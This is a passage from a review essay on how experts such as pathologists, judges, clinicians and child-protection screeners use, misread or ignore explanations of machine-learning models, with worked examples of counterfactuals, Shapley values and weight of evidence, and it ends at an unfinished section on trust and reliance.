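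Generated images can be hard to read. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to label real tissue images and images generated to make a model respond strongly for one class. The pathologists, who could also answer "uncertain", were less accurate on the generated images and agreed with each other less about them. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used a different method, designed to produce realistic images, which may be easier to recognise. But a realistic image could also contain details that come from the image generator rather than the pathology model.

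### Patterns that may mean nothing

Experts are good at finding meaning in images, and may find it where there is none. In a blinded study, *Histoscope* (2026) had two pathologists judge sets of images that represented automatically discovered features, and they thought 82% of the sets had a single meaning. This shows that the images within most of these sets looked alike to the pathologists, but not that the feature responds to the property they share, or that a diagnosis depends on it.

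Testing many features makes the problem worse. If a team tests 10,000 features for a link with a mutation and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, it should expect about 500 links even if none is real. An expert could probably think of a biological story for many of them.

Indirect evidence of meaning can be weak too. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines models of gene activity in single cells, where between 41% and 55% of the features matched no known biological annotation. Nearly all of these unmatched features were active in the same groups as features that did match. But almost all the features fell into only 6 to 12 groups, so an unmatched feature would almost inevitably share a group with a matched one. The paper concludes that most of the unmatched features are probably not noise, but this doesn't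 show that they are biologically meaningful.

Removing a feature and seeing what happens is one of several checks that don't depend on whether a pattern looks meaningful. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) studied a model that grades prostate cancer from 2,048 features, 69 of which they had named using pathologists' outlines. Removing the named features for a growth pattern eliminated between 49% and 98% of the model's predictions of that pattern. Each removal had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of equally many, equally active features. The names therefore refer to something the model uses, but the other 1,979 features, which have no names, also feed into the grade.

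Another check is to train the autoencoder again, since a second run on the same data can produce different features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, uses this check to decide which features to examine first. Features that reappeared were more often interpretable, but a search limited to them found only just over half of the interpretable ones. Failure to reappear is therefore a reason for caution, but the feature may still be meaningful.

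When a pattern is supposed to be new to medicine, the most useful test is whether it predicts the disease without the original model. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined how one model detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and suspected that the lengths of the fragments mattered. It then trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone, and that model reached an AUC of 0.78. The lengths evidently carry information about who has the disease in those data. The pattern could still be an artefact if, for example, clinics handled patients' blood differently from healthy volunteers' blood. To rule that out, someone would have to know how each clinic collected its samples.

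## Matching explanations to how judges and doctors reason

Unlike a pathologist who finds that a model uses an unnamed feature, a judge usually has words for all the factors behind a defendant's risk score, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. An explanation in those words can still fail if it requires a kind of reasoning that has no place in the judge's decision.

### Eight judges and a risk score

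Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations with eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years of experience, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed this tool to advise judges on whether to release people before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and history to score the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and it flags a high risk of arrest for violence. A table that local officials agree on converts the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can reject. In the study, the recommendations ranged from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

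The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation is the altered input x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the defendant's real record, f is the model (the assessment together with the table), y′ is some other recommendation, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The condition keeps only the records that would lead to y′, and the minimum picks the closest of them.

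Yacoby and colleagues did not stop at one closest record. With nine factors, a computer can try every combination, so they listed every single change that would have altered the recommendation. One invented defendant, who was over 22 and had missed at least two hearings in the past two years, received a D, which meant a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. Four changes would have made a difference:

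| Hypothetical change | New recommendation |
|---|---|
| One missed hearing in the past two years | B (one phone call a month) |
| No earlier prison or jail sentence | C (one meeting a month) |
| Aged 21 or 22 | E (electronic monitoring or home detention) |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | F (no release) |

This list was faithful, because the team produced each line by running the model itself. It also contained no technical terms.

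Judges thought aloud during video sessions of about an hour each. For each case, a judge read the facts and the recommendation, chose release conditions, looked at the list of changes, and said whether they would revise their choice. The judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One judge concluded that a defendant with two missed hearings now had only one. When a list included a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was, although the model treats all pending charges alike. Lists with changes in both directions were especially confusing, because no real defendant could have become both a better and a worse risk. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

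After the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the lists. One asked the question that became the paper's title, and another felt even surer of the original decision. None used the lists as intended, to learn how sensitive the model was. The judges' initial misreading could do harm in a courtroom, since a judge might detain someone because of a conviction that exists only in a hypothetical.

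After four judges had reacted this way, the team improved the training. The first four had read a short tutorial and answered questions about how to read a list, but nobody had suggested what to do with it. The other four got a live presentation with examples of how to use one, such as checking what the model would recommend for a 22-year-old if the defendant had just turned 23. These judges could explain the idea back to the researchers, but when they worked on the cases, they too mistook the hypothetical changes for facts and then ignored them.

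One judge could imagine exceptions. If a single small change moved the recommendation from B to E, this judge would want to know why the model was so sensitive. The list might also help in a live hearing. If the lawyers showed that a defendant who had missed court years ago had since been through treatment, the judge could look up what the model would recommend without the old failure to appear.

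### Legal training or a confusing display

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the difficulty. Law students learn to reason counterfactually in their first year. In a negligence case, they ask whether the plaintiff would still have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful, and in a discrimination case, whether a manager would have dismissed an employee of another race. These questions compare what a person did with what might have happened otherwise. The lists instead showed hypothetical changes to a criminal record, which the defendant could no longer change, to reveal something about the software.

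The team acknowledges that the display may also have been part of the problem. It showed the hypothetical changes in red boxes, the same colour as the model's actual outputs, and the judges then had to answer the question about release again. People who are given new information and then asked the same question may reasonably assume that the information should affect their answer.

People without legal training make a similar mistake. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German healthcare professionals, mostly cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to get worse. Its counterfactual explanation was a table with three hypothetical sets of laboratory values. Six of the professionals initially read the rows as successive measurements. Training in negligence law can't explain their mistake, so the format probably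 caused at least part of the judges' initial confusion.

The format is a less convincing reason for what the judges did once they understood the lists. Ten of the German professionals saw some use for the counterfactuals, while the judges generally saw none. This difference may come from the type of decision rather than from training, since a defendant's record is fixed by the time of the hearing, but a patient's blood values can change by next week, perhaps because of something the doctor does.

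Some of the judges also had little interest in the model. They looked first at the charge and the defendant's history, and one never consulted the recommendations in court. A judge who gives a recommendation little weight has little reason to study what would have changed it. Other judges deferred to the recommendations, one when the scores were very high or very low and another for consistency. A third believed that judges had been asked to follow them, although the training had left the decision to the judges.

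American law does have a counterfactual that resembles the lists. Appeal courts often ask whether a jury would have reached the same verdict without a piece of inadmissible evidence. This question removes one input to the decision and leaves the defendant's conduct unchanged. A judge might therefore find "leaving aside the old missed hearing, the model recommends B" easier to use than a description of an altered defendant. The second round of training did suggest to judges that they could discount a factor in this way, and their decisions stayed the same. However, the boxes they saw during the cases still described changes to the defendant, so the study was not a fair test of the "leaving aside" wording.

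One judge asked why a defendant under 21 with no criminal history had a score of 2 for new criminal activity instead of 1. The lists were not designed to answer that question. The likely reason is age, because the assessment rates young defendants as riskier. Showing how many points each fact added would have answered the question, and the judge could then have decided whether youth should count against this defendant.

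### High ratings from Italian judges

Italian judges reacted much more favourably in a survey by Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*. The team built a model that proposes how much a court should reduce a business's rent after a Covid-19 lockdown, and trained it on the reductions that thirty judges chose in 557 artificial cases. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its proposals differed from the judges' figures by about 11 percentage points on average.

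The survey had 138 participants, all with a legal background, from students to judges. They read one invented case and the model's proposed reduction. Then they saw the three most influential features according to SHAP, followed by three counterfactuals that each changed one of those features. They gave ratings from 1 to 5. Judges rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 4.25, compared with 3.72 for all participants and 3.50 for law students. Judges' confidence in the proposed reduction also rose markedly after they saw the SHAP values, while some other groups' confidence hardly changed.

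These ratings are compatible with the American results, because a judge can welcome information and still not use it, and the Italian participants never had to make a decision. Ratings can also hide a misunderstanding. Yacoby and colleagues noticed the confusion only because the judges were thinking aloud. An Italian judge who mistook a counterfactual for a new fact about the tenant could have given it five out of five without anyone noticing. In the German interviews, 12 of the 15 professionals said the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, even though six of the 15 had at first misread the table.

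The rise in confidence is not clearly an improvement. The survey contained only one case, which had no correct answer, so the SHAP values might have raised confidence in a poor proposal just as much. The people who ran the survey had also built the model.

The two groups of judges faced different tasks as well. Italian judges have to set a fair rent with few fixed criteria. Seeing how the proposed figure would change for a tenant who had lost less income may help them place the case between milder and harsher ones. The American judges were deciding about a person's liberty and were used to working with their model without explanations. The two studies also come from different legal traditions. The American study is the better evidence about how judges use counterfactuals, despite its small size. The Italian survey mainly suggests that judges do not object to counterfactuals in principle.

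Researchers have put far more work into generating counterfactuals than into studying how people use them. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives, reports several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactuals. Yacoby and colleagues cite two surveys of the field that identify the lack of user studies as a problem, and most of the studies that did exist had lay participants.

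*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports interviews with 22 legal professionals about software for skimming and drafting documents. It also cites earlier work in which Solovey and colleagues asked members of the UK judiciary about their needs. The interviews did not test explanations of a model's advice, but one feature of the software is relevant. It fades a document's less important words instead of summarizing the text, because in law even the difference between "will" and "shall" can matter. An explanation of a risk score might likewise need to lead the judge to the court record behind an entry such as "failure to appear". The American judges who wanted to know what a pending charge was were asking for much the same thing.

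### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often want an explanation to help them decide what to do next. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a mock-up of a risk tool to 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers. The tool was meant to predict viral failure, when treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. One participant, who could already judge that risk from the patient's viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on."

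The same participant gave an example of a useful explanation. If the tool gave a 67% risk and attributed part of it to drug use, part to missed medication and part to homelessness, the clinic could ask a social worker to look for housing. A feature attribution can provide such numbers, and the mock-up already included one from LIME. But as with the kidney marker in the Zurich system, the numbers would not measure how much the real risk would fall if the patient had a home.

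Participants also asked for information that they use in their own predictions but that laboratory results do not contain, such as whether the patient has insurance or a supportive family. An explanation cannot make up for a model's lack of this information, but it can make it obvious that the information is missing.

The German heart specialists had the same difficulty with cause and effect. Some read the counterfactual table as a guide to treatment, while others warned against this. One hypothetical row lowered the risk by raising haemoglobin, which might prompt a doctor to give an unnecessary transfusion. Another changed NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain and that doctors cannot adjust directly. One cardiologist objected to a sodium value, saying no patient could survive it. Counterfactuals suit the way doctors think about treatment better than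 they suit a bail decision, so a doctor may be more likely than a judge to act on a misleading one.

In the study by Haas and colleagues, 12 of the 15 clinicians ranked a SHAP bar chart first. They liked being able to see at a glance which values mattered, but wanted the chart to include normal ranges and changes over time. Ten ranked a rule based on two laboratory values last. It was quick to read, but gave experienced cardiologists no new information. Eight participants wanted a combination of methods, for example the chart by default and the counterfactuals one click away. The clinicians ranked the methods on a single patient case and had no real decision to make.

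Developers tend to offer explanations that don't match what clinicians want to know. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. The developers and doctors in the Zurich intensive care unit differed in much the same way.

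The clinicians in the Dutch interviews also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) note that little research has considered what doctors' legal worries mean for the design of explanations. They interviewed ten physicians on the subject.

The need for explanation also varies with the case. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a suggestion about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. A colleague thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

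Disagreement with the model is another reason to ask for an explanation. One of the HIV clinicians would open an explanation if the tool rated a patient high-risk but the clinician judged the risk moderate or low, and probably wouldn't if the two agreed. Some of the cardiologists similarly suggested reserving counterfactuals for predictions that seemed doubtful. This is a sensible way to save time, and it suits a clinician who wants to know whether the prediction reflects something she missed.

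Consulting explanations only when the doctor and the model disagree would not catch a model that is right for a bad reason. When a chest film shows both a collapsed lung and a drain, the radiologist agrees with a classifier that relies on the drain, and so has no reason to open the explanation. To find the fault, someone would also have to examine cases where the two agree. When they disagree, a plausible explanation could lead the doctor to give up a correct diagnosis. A senior doctor interviewed about alerts said that such an explanation would make him or her reconsider.

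Patients may want different explanations than their doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a comparison of physicians and patient proxies, people standing in for patients, in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations based on causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Like the Italian ratings, this satisfaction finding does not show how well people understood the counterfactuals. One of the German cardiologists expected the opposite, and thought patients would prefer a curve to a table of numbers.

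### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Doctors often work by comparing possible diagnoses and asking which findings count for or against each one. An explanation can take the same form. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, called the relevant quantity the weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this patient has a pneumothorax", and e is a finding. P(e | h) is the chance of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is the chance if it is false. If 60% of patients with a pneumothorax have sudden chest pain, compared with 20% of the other patients who come in for an X-ray, the ratio is 3 and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding makes no difference.

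The weights of separate findings can be added. If normal breath sounds on both sides occur in 10% of patients with a pneumothorax and 40% of those without, their weight is log 0.25, or about −1.4. Adding this to the weight of the first finding gives about −0.3, so together the two findings count slightly against a pneumothorax. This addition assumes that within each group of patients, one finding does not make the other more or less likely. If it does, the second weight has to account for the first finding.

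The result also depends on how common the condition is. If one patient in ten has a pneumothorax, the odds before any findings are 1 to 9. The chest pain triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The normal breath sounds then divide the odds by four, lowering the probability to about 8%. Strong evidence for a rare disease can therefore still leave it improbable, so a display that shows only the weights could mislead a doctor.

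Doctors may find the calculation familiar, because medical schools teach the ratio inside the logarithm as the likelihood ratio of a test. A doctor can also compare two diagnoses directly, for example by replacing "not h" with "pneumonia" to see whether a finding favours pneumothorax over pneumonia. SHAP always compares against the model's average output, which is rarely the comparison a doctor has in mind.

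The method needs the probability of each finding under each hypothesis. Many classifiers do not compute these probabilities, so developers have to estimate them separately. The resulting weights may be accurate about patients without being faithful to the classifier, so a doctor would need to know whether the display describes the patients or the classifier.

In 2021, David Alvarez-Melis and colleagues adapted weight of evidence to explain machine learning models and tested the explanations with machine learning practitioners. The practitioners could use them, but some had trouble with the starting probabilities. Doctors might cope better because they learn about likelihood ratios, but none took part in the study.

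### Support without a recommendation

In his 2023 paper *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, computer scientist Tim Miller argues that when a tool recommends an answer and then justifies it, people can easily accept or dismiss the answer without thinking much about the reasons. He would have software work less like Bluster, an adviser who tells people what to do and explains why, and more like Prudence, who asks what they are considering and gives them evidence for and against each option. Miller calls this second approach evaluative AI.

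A doctor who suspected a pneumothorax would name the diagnoses she was considering, and the software would show which findings support or contradict each one. She would then make the diagnosis herself. Miller's approach does not require a particular formula for supplying the evidence, but weight of evidence is an obvious choice.

This resembles how several of the American judges described their work. They read the facts of the case first and looked at the recommendation later, if at all. But it would not suit everything they used the model for. The judge who followed recommendations for the sake of consistency would have no recommendation to follow, and two judges who saw the same evidence could still impose different conditions.

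Clinicians might find the approach slow. The cardiologists who disliked reading a table of numbers would have more to read, and the HIV clinician who wanted the tool to suggest an intervention would get no suggestion without proposing one first. A doctor may also fail to think of the right diagnosis. Software could add hypotheses to the doctor's list, but if it put the most probable one at the top, many doctors would presumably read that as a recommendation.

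Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the two ideas together in 2024, using weight of evidence to produce the arguments for and against each hypothesis. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model than people who received a recommendation, but under-reliance rose slightly. The task was estimating house prices, and few people have a trained way of reasoning about this that the software could match.

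In an experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasons that included grounds for ruling diagnoses out led to the most accurate diagnoses, according to LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*. But those reasons came with a suggested diagnosis, so Miller's proposal to leave out the recommendation still needs to be tested with doctors.

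## What makes an explanation usable: wording, length and interaction

An explanation is usable if the expert can get what they need from it, correctly and in the time available. Even an explanation that suits the way a doctor reasons can fail because she misreads a label or runs out of time. To test usability, researchers need to time experts as they answer questions with known answers. Many instead ask participants how helpful they found an explanation, which mainly measures whether they like it. That is a poor guide to whether they use it correctly. The German clinicians, for example, praised a table that some of them had at first misread.

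### Features that people can read

A feature attribution is only as clear as the features it lists. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe projects in five fields, including child protection and heart surgery. In all five, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention "interpretable features" and found that only 30 gave any definition or measure of the term. Their own list has ten properties:

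| Property | Meaning | Who is most likely to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Developers and theorists |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts its format | Developers and theorists |
| Model-ready | Has the exact form used in training | Developers and theorists |
| Readable | Contains no codes the reader doesn't know | Decision makers and people affected |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural phrasing | Decision makers and people affected |
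| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Decision makers and people affected |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Potentially everyone |
| Abstract concept | Combines several features under a term from the field | Potentially everyone |
| Trackable | Links back to the raw data | Potentially everyone |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it from the raw data | Potentially everyone |

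People who check a model for fairness may need properties from any part of the list, depending on their training.

Experts in different fields wanted opposite kinds of features. Clinicians who treated heart surgery patients found an average pulse less useful than the original pulse signal, so they needed features they could trace and recalculate. People who design or teach online courses preferred a summary such as "participation" to separate counts of videos watched and forum posts written. Advice to simplify the features would have suited only the course designers and teachers.

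Suppose a child-protection model receives the invented feature "n_ref_24m_z = 1.6". The last letter means that developers subtracted the average from the original number and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.25, the original number is

2 + 1.6 × 1.25 = 4

A social worker could use this version: "There have been four reports about this child in the past two years. The average for reported children is two." Adding the dates of the reports would make the feature trackable. Stating whether two calls about the same incident count as one report or two would help make it simulatable. These changes don't affect faithfulness, because the model still receives 1.6 and the feature's contribution stays the same.

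Some translations of a model's features into plain language can mislead. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the effect of race on a reoffending score by including race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". A judge would find that label easy to read but would have no way of knowing what it included. Grouped features are safer if the reader can see how much each feature in the group contributes.

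### What confused the child-protection screeners

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. They decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate, and were about to get a model that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and gives it as a score from 1 to 20. The model is a weighted sum of 461 features, a type that researchers often call readable.

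The researchers first watched the screeners at work. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing factors that raise the risk against factors that protect the child. Three teams then tried the score, without any explanation, on past cases. When it disagreed with them, they had no clear way to proceed. One team said it did not understand the score well enough to use it properly.

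The researchers designed five displays. One listed each factor's contribution, calculated with SHAP, and another let screeners change a factor and see the new score. The others showed similar past cases, the model's most important factors overall, and the typical factors at each score. Screeners objected to the similar cases, because their practice discourages judging one family by what happened to another, and the team left that display out of the formal study.

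Thirteen screeners tried the other four displays and completed 73 case reviews. They called the list of contributions helpful in 91.8% of the reviews, the typical factors in 20.5% and the changeable factors in 16.4%. Nobody ever chose the overall ranking. Their comments led to three changes in the list:

| Source of confusion | Change |
|---|---|
| More than 400 factors, many with almost no weight | Ten factors by default, with a button for the rest |
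| Age as a number and again as several age bands, sometimes with very different contributions | One entry, with the contributions added together |
| "Child has siblings: False" | "Child does not have siblings" |

The team had already replaced "feature" with "factor", the word screeners use. It also avoided "positive contribution", because a social worker would not see a higher risk of harm as positive.

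The age entries can be combined because Shapley values are designed to add up. If "under one year old" contributes +0.30 and "age in years" contributes −0.05, the combined entry is +0.25. However, cutting the list to ten can hide dozens of small contributions that together outweigh a large one, so a screener might need to know how much of the score the hidden factors account for.

Better wording could not solve every problem. One screener understood that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score, but could not imagine how this would protect the child. The link might reflect how staff fill in records, in which case the developers should check it. Removing the entry from the display but not from the model would hide the problem without fixing it.

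Developers can also remove such features from the model itself. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), Alexandra Zytek says her team retrained the child-protection model on only interpretable features with an "almost negligible" loss of performance, though the article gives no figures.

The screeners' ratings are good evidence of which display they wanted. The study could not measure whether any display improved their decisions, because the researchers used artificial data with no real outcomes.

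### How much there is time to read

The screeners thought the overall ranking and the typical factors contained too much information for live decisions, but might be useful in training. Staff in intensive care have even less time. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* interviewed 14 Australian doctors and nurses about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs are likely to set off the hospital's alarm system. Half wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A junior doctor said the tools people actually use "are the ones that require the least amount of effort".

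They also objected to information they already had. The tool might list a patient's length of stay as a reason for an alert, but one nurse pointed out that staff already know longer stays bring more complications. Ten of the 14 wanted to see data they could act on in time, such as a trend in blood pressure.

These requests are hard to fit into a short explanation. Nine participants also asked for more about the patient, such as medical history and other illnesses, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. The study recommends a short display with more detail on demand. For example, an alert might show a colour and three reasons, and a click could open the patient's history.

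The evidence that longer explanations slow experts down is mostly indirect. Screeners complained about long lists, and people in an earlier study found explanations with more than 32 concepts much less useful. But neither the Colorado team nor the Australian one timed the same experts using short and long versions of the same explanation. Extra reading can also be worth the time, as it seems to have been for the radiologists whose diagnoses were most accurate when they were given step-by-step reasons.

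### Two explanations of one alert

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output. Suppose a model gives a patient with normal vital signs a risk of 0.10. It adds 0.40 if the breathing rate or the oxygen saturation is abnormal, but adds nothing more if both are. It adds another 0.10 for a fast heart rate. The model therefore gives a patient with all three problems a risk of 0.60.

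One method calculates Shapley values, with the normal patient as the starting point. The other resets one measurement at a time to normal and records how far the risk falls.

| Feature | Shapley value | Fall in risk after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.20 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.20 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

According to the Shapley values, breathing rate and oxygen saturation matter most. According to the other method, only heart rate matters, because resetting either breathing measurement leaves the other abnormal. Both columns are accurate. The Shapley values divide the credit for the whole risk, while the resets measure what would happen if one measurement alone were normal. A nurse who saw the columns labeled "Method 1" and "Method 2" could not know this. The display would look the same if the methods disagreed because one was a poor approximation.

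The Australian clinicians saw two real examples of such disagreement. Each display listed the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

Most of the clinicians were not troubled, since they would examine the patient after an alert anyway. A senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Some preferred one method to the other, and a neonatal specialist chose the one that fitted their existing beliefs. An explanation chosen this way is plausible but may not be faithful.

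The clinicians' tolerance of different reasons for the same alert is reasonable when the alert only prompts them to check on the patient. It would be riskier if the listed factor determined the treatment. The study also included only correct alerts, whereas clinicians on a ward don't know whether an alert is correct when they read the explanation. The study therefore can't show how they would react if two methods gave different reasons for a false alarm.

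### A search tool that pathologists could steer

Experts cannot ask a static explanation follow-up questions. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents software that lets pathologists respond to what they see. A pathologist who is unsure about a tissue sample gives the software an image, and it finds similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses. Which similarities matter depends on the case, and the software may match the colour of the stain when the pathologist cares about the shape of a gland.

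A neural network turns every image into a list of 128 numbers, which the software treats as a point in space, and the search returns the nearest points. Pathologists can change the search in three ways:

- *By region:* they crop the image to the part that matters, and the software searches with the crop.
- *By example:* they mark good results, and the software searches from the average of those images' points.
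- *By concept:* they move a slider for a property such as "fused glands".

The slider uses a concept activation vector v, as in TCAV, and shifts the search point q by an amount s that the pathologist chooses:

q′ = q + s × v

In two dimensions, with q = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and s = 0.5, the search moves to q + sv = (2.3, 1.4) and returns the images nearest to that point. In a blinded comparison, pathologists rated the presence of the chosen concept 5.4 out of 7 with such a shift and 2.6 without it.

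The sliders sometimes had unexpected effects. Moving the "fused glands" slider in the negative direction could bring up images with no glands instead of the separate glands pathologists expected. The team therefore trained some vectors using images of the opposite concept for comparison. At its highest setting, the "fused glands" slider sometimes returned harmless supporting tissue that looked similar.

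Twelve pathologists each examined six difficult prostate images, three with these controls and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. They rated the usefulness of the images they found at 4.7 out of 7 with the controls and 3.7 with the list, and reported slightly less effort with the controls. On average, they moved to another page of results 0.4 times with the controls and 2.6 times with the list. All 12 preferred the controls. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with the controls, but the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

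A round with the sliders took 15 seconds, while a round of refining by example took a median of 86 seconds, probably because pathologists had to choose the examples and then judge whether the results had improved.

Pathologists also used the controls to investigate the software. When it returned odd results, they wondered whether these were errors or pointed to something they had missed. Some cropped out the part of the image they suspected was responsible and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that was evidence that the cropped part had caused them. The evidence was faithful because it came from running the software.

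The freedom to adjust a search could also mislead pathologists. They may keep adjusting it until most results share the suspected diagnosis, then take this for confirmation. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it". Cai and colleagues suggest that the software could point out searches the user has not tried, but they did not test this.

### What pathologists want to know before the first case

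Some questions about an AI system are easier to answer before work begins than during a case. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and weaknesses, its point of view, and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as how strictly each one grades.

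In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) turned these wishes into training slides. Standard accuracy figures were little help because pathologists did not know how to apply them in their work. They also did not know how their own error rates compared with the model's. The team found that the model was better than general pathologists at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. So in the slides, they advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the model's answer carefully if it was group 1.

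Preparing the slides also exposed gaps in the developers' knowledge. For instance, pathologists wanted to know how the model handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the images in a way that could answer this. Adding more detailed labels later helped improve both the model and the training material.

Of 17 pathologists who gave feedback after using the model, nine mentioned the advice about the two grade groups. Without the model, those nine graded 71% of cases correctly and the other eight 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the model, the nine graded 78% correctly and the eight 72%. The advice may have helped, but the team made this comparison only after seeing who remembered it, and more attentive pathologists might have both remembered the advice and used the model better. The other eight did not mention the advice despite weekly reminders, so a single introduction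 is probably not enough.

### Asking questions in a chat

A chat assistant should let experts ask a question without knowing which chart answers it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026) compared such an assistant with a conventional dashboard. Both explained the same decision tree for heart disease, using SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing a patient's values.

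In the chat, a language model translates a question such as "Which feature mattered most for patient 42?" into a command. Ordinary software runs the command and displays the result in a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it cannot misreport it. It can still produce the wrong command, and the model tested in the study handled 87% of 343 test requests correctly.

The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers suggested that they had improperly used AI or taken part only for the payment. The remaining five had backgrounds in healthcare, but several were students, and the group is far too small to show which interface is better in general.

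When the five participants used the chat, four correctly named the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. When they used the dashboard, all five answered the equivalent question about another patient incorrectly, naming the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard showed the patient's ranking and the overall ranking side by side, and two participants wrote that they were unsure which one to use. In the chat, one participant who was asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease named the language model that ran the conversation instead. Someone who makes that mistake in a clinic could judge the prediction by the reputation of the wrong system.

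Participants generally found the chat easier to use and its explanations clearer, but the median ratings for trust and future use were the same for both interfaces. The three participants who gave interviews all wanted a combination of the two interfaces. Neither interface solved the problem of local wording. A participant in Estonian primary care had to convert cholesterol values from milligrams per decilitre to the unit that doctors there use. The same participant pointed out that family doctors have no access to one of the model's features, a count of blood vessels visible in a scan.

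### Explanations without code

Domain experts may also want to explore a model themselves. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to DashAI, free software for training models through menus. Besides SHAP, DashAI offers permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. It also draws partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average output changes as one feature varies.

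Ten machine learning novices and ten machine learning experts tried it. All of them managed to produce and analyse a permutation ranking, 90% did so with a partial dependence plot, and 80% did so with a SHAP explanation of a single case. Novices tended to be more satisfied, though the difference could be due to chance, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete.

A doctor would probably count as a novice in this study, but the study did not select novices for their knowledge of a field. Someone who knows neither machine learning nor the subject of the data has little basis for noticing that an explanation is incomplete or that a feature makes no sense. The study supports the claim that people can operate such tools without programming, but the novices' high satisfaction does not show whether a doctor would draw the right conclusion from the resulting chart.

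## Trust, reliance and the difference between them

A doctor can find an explanation clear, trust the model more because of it, and then accept a wrong diagnosis. To see whether the explanation helped, researchers need to know how much the doctor trusts the model, what she does with its advice, and whether the advice was right.

### What the terms mean

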